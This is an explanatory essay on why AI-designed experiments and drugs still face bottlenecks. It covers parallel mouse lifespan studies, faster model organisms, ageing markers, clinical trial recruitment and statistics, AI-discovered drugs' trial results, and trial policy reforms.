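Extra equipment saves time only when researchers use it to run experiments in parallel instead of waiting for the results of one before starting the next. Suppose a team is looking for the best anti-ageing treatment for mice. It must choose a drug, a dose, a starting age and a second drug to add, with three options for each. It could test three drugs, take the best, test that one at three doses, and so on through four rounds. Or it could test all 81 combinations (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) at once. As a compromise, it could settle two choices at a time, testing nine combinations in each of two rounds.

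Austad and colleagues put the cost of a lifespan study at $100,000 to $300,000. The table assumes $200,000 and three and a half years.

| Rounds | Studies in total | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | $2.4 million | 14 years |
| 2 | 18 | $3.6 million | 7 years |
| 1 | 81 | $16.2 million | 3.5 years |

Running two rounds instead of four cuts the time in half and costs 50% more. Running one round instead of two cuts the time in half again but costs 4.5 times as much. With eight choices instead of four, a single round would take 6,561 studies and cost $1.3 billion. Good judgement greatly lowers these costs. If AI could rule out one option for each of the four choices in advance, only 16 combinations would remain, and testing them all would cost $3.2 million.

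Better design can save even more. Statisticians can pick nine of the 81 combinations so that each option appears three times, each time with a different option for every other choice. If the effects of the four choices add up, a team can find the best option for each by comparing averages after one round, for $1.8 million. But biological effects often interact. The US Interventions Testing Program, which tests possible anti-ageing drugs in mice at three laboratories simultaneously, found that the diabetes drug canagliflozin lengthened males' lives and shortened females' when treatment began at 16 months. Females that took it throughout adult life lived about as long as usual. A team that tested only nine combinations could easily draw the wrong conclusion about a drug like that.

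Running every branch at once works only if the researchers are waiting for information. A breeder who wants three mutations in one wheat plant is waiting for parent plants, and more greenhouses won't let the breeder skip a generation. The researchers also have to know the options beforehand. Lenski told Fox that the most interesting outcomes had not occurred to him when he began.

Laboratories can shorten some experiments by raising animals to the required age before they know what they will test. Most of the drugs that succeeded in the Interventions Testing Program also worked when mice first took them in late middle age, typically at 16 to 20 months. A laboratory that keeps 20-month-old mice in stock could therefore test a new drug in roughly two years instead of three or four. This too takes space and money, because the laboratory would have to house and feed many mice in the meantime.

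### Faster organisms and faster harvests

McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli* with *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that can double in 9.4 minutes. Growing *E. coli* takes up to 90% of the experimental time in routine cloning, according to *High-cell-density cultivation of Vibrio natriegens in a low-chloride chemically defined medium*. At 90%, halving the growth time would make cloning about 1.8 times as fast. In *Efficient natural plasmid transformation of Vibrio natriegens enables zero-capital molecular biology*, researchers added DNA to *V. natriegens* at 9 a.m. and could see colonies by 3:30 p.m.

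The saving over a whole research career is smaller, because biologists do much besides cloning. One participant in a discussion at Asimov Press guessed that faster microbes would save a month or two over a PhD. Switching also has drawbacks. *Is faster always better?* (Brückner, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) points out that *V. natriegens* needs salt and more than twice as much oxygen, and that biologists have fewer genetic tools for it and may have to rework their established procedures.

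Bacteria have little room to grow faster. As APS Physics explains, a cell can't double in less time than one of its ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, takes to make the proteins for another ribosome. An *E. coli* ribosome contains roughly 7,500 amino acids and can join about 20 a second, so doubling takes at least about six minutes. Evolution approaches such limits slowly. *A Long Way Left Up Darwin's Mountain* (Zimmer, 2013) reports that Lenski's bacteria took 55 minutes to double in their sparse medium, and that the team expected them to need 23 minutes after another million years.

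McCarty also proposes cloning DNA without organisms, which would save a day or two per experiment. Cell-free mixtures already let automated laboratories test thousands of reactions without growing cells for each one. These mixtures are suitable for studying molecules, but not for measuring how long an organism lives.

Ageing can be studied faster in the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which ages about 50 times as fast as a mouse, so a study that takes three and a half years in mice would take under a month in worms. Austad and colleagues mention a plan to test a million treatments on worms for less than $5 million. But nobody knows how often a drug that works in worms will work in mice. Rapamycin, an immune-suppressing drug, lengthens life in both, whereas acarbose lengthens the lives of mice by altering digestion in ways that have no clear parallel in worms. If the worm test had a predictive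 validity of only 0.1, the treatment that did best in worms out of a million would be about half a standard deviation better than average in mice. A test with a validity of 0.6 would do as well with only three treatments to choose from.

Speed breeding, which uses 22 hours of light a day and early harvesting, cuts a wheat generation from at least four months to 8 to 10 weeks. The time saved over a complete breeding programme depends on what else the programme includes. *Simulations of rate of genetic gain in dry bean breeding programs* assumes that speed breeding fits the first four of eight yearly generations into one year, so the programme takes five years instead of eight.

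Field trials add to that time. *Research and developmental strategies to hasten the improvement of orphan crops* gives three to seven years for conventional breeding, about four for tests of yield, disease and quality, and one to three for release. Even if breeding were instant, testing and release would take five to seven years. Breeders can plant trials in more places at once, but they also want to see how a variety performs in the weather of different years.

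### Early markers in place of a lifespan

Researchers would save the most time by not waiting for the mice to die. Austad and colleagues propose 12 "aging rate indicators", traits that differ between slow-ageing mice and ordinary mice of the same age and sex. One is the amount of a heat-producing protein in fat. Ordinary markers measure how much an animal has aged, so researchers need two readings some time apart to work out how fast it is ageing. An aging rate indicator is meant to give the rate from a single reading.

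In most of the studies so far, mice started a drug or diet at four months old and researchers examined them at twelve months. If the indicators are reliable, a test would take about a quarter as long as a lifespan study and cost a twentieth as much. The team with 81 combinations could then test them all in a year for about $0.8 million.

A marker that changes in mice known to age slowly still needs further validation. It must also distinguish drugs that will lengthen life from drugs that won't. Most of the evidence comes from one laboratory group, so others need to repeat the work. Researchers also need to measure the marker in ordinary young mice and see whether it predicts which of them live longest. That requires a blood test, because many current indicators are in organs such as the liver and brain.

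Drugs that failed are as important for validation as drugs that worked. The Interventions Testing Program publishes both kinds of result and has stored tissue from 22-month-old mice since its 2015 cohort, so researchers could do part of the check without raising new animals. But the sample is small. *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality* reports that the programme has tested 62 drugs and that about a quarter had positive effects. If researchers checked a marker against all the failed drugs and it wrongly indicated that 20% of them worked, that error rate would still be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way.

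Machine-learning models that estimate lifespan from molecules in the blood have already produced false positives. In work that Austad and colleagues describe, researchers trained such models on male mice given four of five life-extending treatments. The models correctly predicted longer lives for males given the fifth, whichever treatment the researchers left out. But models trained on males also predicted longer lives for females on two drugs that don't lengthen female lives.

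A marker that gives some false positives can still be a useful filter. About 15% of the treatments that enter the Interventions Testing Program lengthen life at the first dose tested. Suppose 80% of effective drugs and 20% of ineffective ones pass a marker test. Of 100 drugs, 12 that work and 17 that don't would pass, so 41% of the drugs given a lifespan study would succeed. Screening all 100 and running lifespan studies on the 29 that pass would cost about $6.8 million, compared with $20 million for 100 lifespan studies, but would miss three effective drugs.

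Using the marker as a filter, though, adds a year of screening before the three-and-a-half-year lifespan study, so each successful drug takes longer to prove. The marker saves time only if researchers trust it enough to choose their next experiment without waiting for the mice to die. But a drug may change the marker without changing ageing. Exercise, for instance, might raise some of the proteins on the list whether or not it slows ageing. The more candidates an AI system screens, the more likely it is to find drugs that improve the marker without slowing ageing, so researchers would still have to run some lifespan studies as a check.

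To find similar indicators for people, Austad and colleagues suggest taking blood from several hundred healthy adults aged about 55 or 60, sampling them again ten years later, and looking for substances in the first sample that predicted how fast each person aged.

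## Clinical trials: patients, outcomes and years

A drug that works in mice still has to go through clinical trials, which usually take longer than the mouse studies. The median drug spent ten years in clinical development in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. Patients may take the drug for only a small part of that time. Much of the rest is spent recruiting them, preparing the next trial and waiting for decisions, and AI-designed drugs face the same delays.

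### Three phases

| Stage | People | Question | Usual length | Share that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 58% |
| Review | None | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 8 to 12 months | 91% |

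The sizes and lengths of the three phases are US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures, reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The success rates are from the trade group BIO and cover 2011 to 2020. Multiplying them gives 7.9%, so about 13 drugs enter phase 1 for each one that reaches the market.

Even the longest times in the table add up to less than eight years. The median is higher partly because companies often run several trials in a phase, and partly because they take time to plan, fund and set up the next trial. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the gaps between trials grew by three months in 2025.

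A single trial costs little compared with developing a drug. Linda Martin and colleagues reported in 2017 that the median trial cost $3.4 million in phase 1, $8.6 million in phase 2 and $21.4 million in phase 3, or about $33 million for one of each. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* cites an average development cost of $879 million. Most of the difference comes from failed drugs, extra trials and the cost of tying up money for years. Cancer drugs do worse than average. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites 10.8 years for the three phases and a chance of success below 5%.

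### Recruiting, waiting and review

The development of rentosertib shows how time is divided between drug design and clinical trials. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, used its software to choose the protein that rentosertib blocks and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from target to candidate took about 18 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first phase 3 patient had received a dose. Proffitt (2026) gives the company's plan for the next four years in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*.

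| Stage | Planned end | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting 320 patients | November 2028 | 26 |
| Treating the last patient for 52 weeks | November 2029 | 12 |
| Analysing the results | December 2029 | 1 |
| Preparing the application | March 2030 | 3 |
| Review | September 2030 | 6 |

Recruiting takes more than half of the 48 months. The trial has 47 centres in China (McTiernan, 2026, *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*), so each centre has to find about seven patients, or one every four months. About 5 million people worldwide have the disease, but the company needs patients who meet the trial's conditions, live near a participating hospital and accept a roughly one-in-two chance of getting a placebo. If twice as many centres each recruited at the same rate, the planned trial would be 13 months shorter. AI could also help by searching medical records for people who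 qualify.

Insilico Medicine's whole project should take nearly 11 years, counted from the end of 2019, when the company chose its target. Designing the drug took 18 months, and each patient takes it for 12 weeks in phase 2 and 52 weeks in phase 3, a total of under 15 months. That leaves about eight years for animal tests, phase 1, recruitment, paperwork and gaps. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told Proffitt that after the design stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Even if the design had taken no time, the project would be only 1.16 times as fast.

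### Why a better drug shortens its own trial

Many trials measure how long patients go before an event such as death, relapse or infection. The hazard is the rate of these events among patients who have not yet had one. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of events, because patients who stay well reveal little about the difference between the groups.

The statistician David Schoenfeld worked out how many events a trial needs. Let HR be the hazard ratio, meaning the hazard with the drug divided by the hazard without it. With two equal groups and d events in total, chance gives the logarithm of the measured ratio a standard deviation of about 2/√d. For a 90% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual two-sided 5% level, the true logarithm must be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 of these standard deviations away from zero. Solving for d gives

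$$d = \frac{4\,(1.96+1.28)^2}{(\ln \mathrm{HR})^2} \approx \frac{42}{(\ln \mathrm{HR})^2}$$

The last column below assumes that 1,000 patients all start on the same day and that 18% of untreated patients have an event in the first year.

| Reduction in hazard | Events needed | Time to reach them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,787 | Never, with only 1,000 patients |
| 25% | 508 | 4.1 years |
| 40% | 162 | 13 months |
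| 50% | 88 | 7 months |

A trial of a drug that halves the hazard needs about a sixth as many events as a trial of one that cuts it by a quarter, and in this example it finishes more than three years sooner. Enrolling 2,000 patients instead of 1,000 would shorten the weaker drug's trial to 1.7 years, but the company would have to recruit them all first.

Rentosertib's phase 3 trial measures the decline in lung function over a fixed year, so a better drug would still need the full year but fewer patients. A drug with twice the effect would need about a quarter as many, so 80 patients could replace 320 and recruiting could take under seven months. Regulators might refuse a trial that small because it would miss most uncommon side effects.

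Companies also have to plan a trial before they know how good the drug is. They usually let independent statisticians look at the results partway through, so that the trial of a very good drug can end early, as happened with Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Years of research on related viruses had helped Moderna and US government scientists settle the vaccine's design on 13 January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genome.

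| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Days |
|---|---|
| From final design to the first volunteer's dose | 63 |
| Early trials, until the main trial began | 133 |
| Main trial, until its first result | 112 |
| Further analysis and FDA authorisation | 32 |

Moderna's main vaccine trial recruited more than 30,000 volunteers at 99 centres in about three months, or roughly 300 per centre. The centres could accept healthy adults, and the government paid for much of the work. Moderna had planned for 151 infections, but the first 95 were enough to show a very strong effect because 90 of them were in the placebo group. To check safety, the FDA also wanted at least half of the volunteers followed for two months after the second dose, which was given four weeks after the first. Even a perfect vaccine would therefore have needed about three months in the main trial.

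### Patients, hospitals and wasted trials

Few patients join trials, so the number of places could grow considerably. *National Estimates of the Participation of Patients With Cancer in Clinical Research* (2024), by Joseph Unger and colleagues, uses records from hospitals that treat more than 70% of newly diagnosed American cancer patients. According to Fred Hutch's *One in five people with cancer participate in medical research studies* (2024), the study found that 7.1% of patients joined a treatment trial, compared with earlier estimates of 2% to 3%. The share was 21.6% at cancer centres designated by the National Cancer Institute and 4.1% at community hospitals.

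Three times as many patients would take part if every hospital enrolled them at the designated centres' rate, though this estimate is probably too high because some patients travel to those centres to join a trial. But the designated centres also get public money for research staff and infrastructure, and community hospitals could use such funding too. Choosing hospitals better would also help. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development found in 2013 that about 11% of centres in a trial never enrolled a patient. Cancer trials still recruit much more slowly than trials in other fields, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026).

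There is no sign that trial capacity is growing nearly as fast as AI. Companies started almost 49,000 trials in the ten years to 2023, or about 4,900 a year, according to ITIF (2024), an American think tank. *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (Muscara and Noll, 2026) found that 4,364 company trials finished or reached their main result in 2025, 11% fewer than the year before. The fall partly reflects decisions made years earlier, when many of those trials began.

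Poor organisation wasted much of the capacity for clinical trials during the pandemic. Janet Woodcock, then a senior US health official, expected only about 6% of the groups in COVID-19 treatment trials to yield usable data, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force 'Soul Searching' Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System*. In 2021 Kevin Bugin and Woodcock found that about 5% of the groups were both randomised and large enough. Among randomised trials of the leading candidate treatments, half had a planned enrolment of 140 patients or fewer. Even if a quarter of 140 patients died, the trial would record only 35 deaths, far fewer than the 88 needed to detect a halving of the death rate.

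Britain's RECOVERY trial tested several treatments in one large trial across the country's hospitals, and showed within about 100 days that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Trials of this kind, which use a master protocol, can compare several treatments with the same untreated group. Testing five treatments in separate trials with 200 patients in each group requires 2,000 patients, but one combined trial requires 1,200. However, most of the 16 such studies in BioCentury's *Mastering master protocols* fell short of expectations, with RECOVERY and one other trial the exceptions.

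### AI-designed drugs in patients

In rentosertib's phase 2a trial, published in 2025, 71 patients took either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 with the placebo, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), published by PUMCH, the hospital that led the trial. The most common side effects were diarrhoea and abnormal liver function. With only about 18 patients in each group, the uncertainty ranges around the two averages overlapped, so the result justifies a larger trial but doesn't show that the drug works.

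Across all AI-discovered drugs, the evidence of better results is strongest in phase 1. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* cites a count by Jayatunga and colleagues in which 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in phase 1 (87%) and 4 of 10 in phase 2 (40%). With only ten drugs, the true phase 2 rate could be from about 12% to 74%. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, gives a newer comparison of small drug companies over the latest three years. Their AI-enabled drugs had a 75% success rate in phase 1, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs, but did no better than those drugs in phase 2.

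The advantage of AI-designed drugs in phase 1 may come from the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most of these drugs rely on familiar biology and chemistry, which are less likely to cause safety problems. A safe drug will still fail in phase 2 if it targets the wrong protein.

Safer drugs also save little trial capacity. If phase 1 success rose from 52% to 75% and nothing else changed, nine drugs would enter phase 1 for each approval instead of 13. But each approval would still require between six and seven drugs in phase 2 and about two in phase 3, where most of the patients are.

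Several AI-designed or AI-selected drugs have already failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, describes a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS that did not get past an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* also describes a Recursion drug that showed limited efficacy and one that Exscientia dropped after a competitor's data looked poor. Failures like these are normal for new drugs, so they don't show that AI does worse than people.

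As of November 2026, the FDA had approved no AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI. A decision on zasocitinib is due in early 2027, but people disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered because its designers used physics simulations as well as machine learning. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites 117 AI-enabled drugs in human trials, which should allow much better estimates of success rates within a few years.

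### Ten times as many candidates, or better ones

Suppose trials have room for 100 new drugs a year and 10% of them succeed. AI could supply ten times as many candidates, or it could raise the success rate to 30%. In the table, the best tenth of all candidates would succeed if tested, and companies choose which 100 to test either at random or by using a ranking with a given predictive validity.

| Change | Successes per 100 drugs tested |
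|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Ten times the candidates, chosen at random | 10 |
| Ten times the candidates, ranking validity 0.3 | 22 |
| Ten times the candidates, ranking validity 0.5 | 32 |
| Success rate of 30%, no extra candidates | 30 |

Extra candidates are worthless if nobody can tell which are better, but with a good ranking they are worth about as much as tripling the success rate. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares trials to a slow toll booth that holds up a Ferrari as long as an old Toyota. The comparison fits a company that picks candidates for trials at random, but a company that can rank them keeps the weaker ones out of trials.

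The historical record so far supports Pearlman. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* notes that the number of drugs in development has doubled while the FDA still approves around 50 new drugs a year. The company sells a faster way to develop drugs, so it has an interest in blaming trials, but we would expect this pattern if extra candidates came without better ways to choose among them.

The table also treats capacity as a number of drugs, though patients are more often the limit. If each drug has one trial per phase, with 60 people in phase 1, 200 in phase 2 and 1,000 in phase 3, then at BIO's success rates each approved drug takes about 4,000 volunteers, including those who tested drugs that failed. Doubling phase 2 success would lower this only to about 3,000, because the additional drugs that passed would go on to phase 3, where nearly half would still fail. The same number of volunteers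 would therefore yield about a third more approvals. Raising phase 3 success from 58% to 80% would help about as much.

### Long trials and missing human data

The length of trials also influences which drugs companies develop. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before trials begin, so a longer trial leaves less time to sell the drug without competitors. The law restores only some of the lost time. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that companies invest less in cancer treatments for patients who are likely to live longer, because trials that measure survival take longer in those patients.

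For blood cancers, regulators have long accepted surrogate endpoints, which are early signs such as the disappearance of cancer cells. Companies invested more in these cancers, and the link between long survival and low investment was much weaker. Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed in a single year lost about 890,000 years of life because of long trials for other cancers. AI that designs drugs more cheaply doesn't remove the bias against long trials, and research on early cancer and prevention could fall further behind if companies first use AI where results come fastest.

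Like markers of ageing, surrogate endpoints can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. In 1989, a trial that counted deaths found that two of the drugs more than doubled the number of deaths.

Jack Scannell and the writer Ruxandra Teslo want companies to run more human trials and start them sooner. In Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell points out that about 90% of projects fail in people, although the drugs presumably worked in mice and cells first. Early human trials would expose such failures sooner and give AI models better data to learn from. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, written by an investor, agrees that rising trial costs are the main reason drugs have become more expensive to develop, but still expects AI to find better drugs.

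Small trials can be useful for detecting large, quick effects. With 21 patients in each group, a trial has a 90% chance of detecting a change of one standard deviation in, say, a blood protein. Detecting half that change takes 84 per group. Many COVID-19 trials, by contrast, looked for a modest fall in deaths with only 140 patients. The main drawback of small trials for quick effects is that volunteers would take less-tested drugs, so the trials would need low doses and careful monitoring.

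### How much of the delay is policy

Governments have recently tried to speed up trials in several ways.

| Country | Change | Likely saving |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Since 2025, vouchers for some drugs that promise a decision in one or two months | Up to about 10 months, once |
| United States | In 2026, FDA leaders made one main trial plus supporting evidence the default, instead of two main trials | Mostly patients and money |
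| United Kingdom | New rules since April 2026 combine safety and ethics review; the government wants trials set up in 150 days, down from about 250 | About 3 months per trial |
| China | Since 2025, a 30-working-day route to approve trials of some innovative drugs, instead of 60 | About 6 weeks per trial |

Dropping the second main trial saves little time if a company would have run both at once, but it frees patients for trials of other drugs. The largest time savings in the table come from the American voucher and the British set-up target. If a drug somehow got both, and saved 100 days in each of three trials, the total saving would be about 20 months, a sixth of the ten-year median.

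A broader definition of policy would include the rules on who may join a trial and which outcomes count. For rentosertib, a 26-week trial would save six months but provide less evidence about whether the benefit lasts. For early cancer, a reliable surrogate endpoint could save many years, but researchers would need evidence that it is reliable as well as permission to use it.

Most of the remaining avoidable delay seems to come from money and organisation. Fifteen months passed between the publication of rentosertib's phase 2a results and the first phase 3 dose. Moderna began its main trial less than five months after its first human dose, because the US government was paying and preparation for each stage began before the previous one had finished. Doing that for every promising drug would be expensive, since most still fail, and it would need far more trial staff than hospitals have now.
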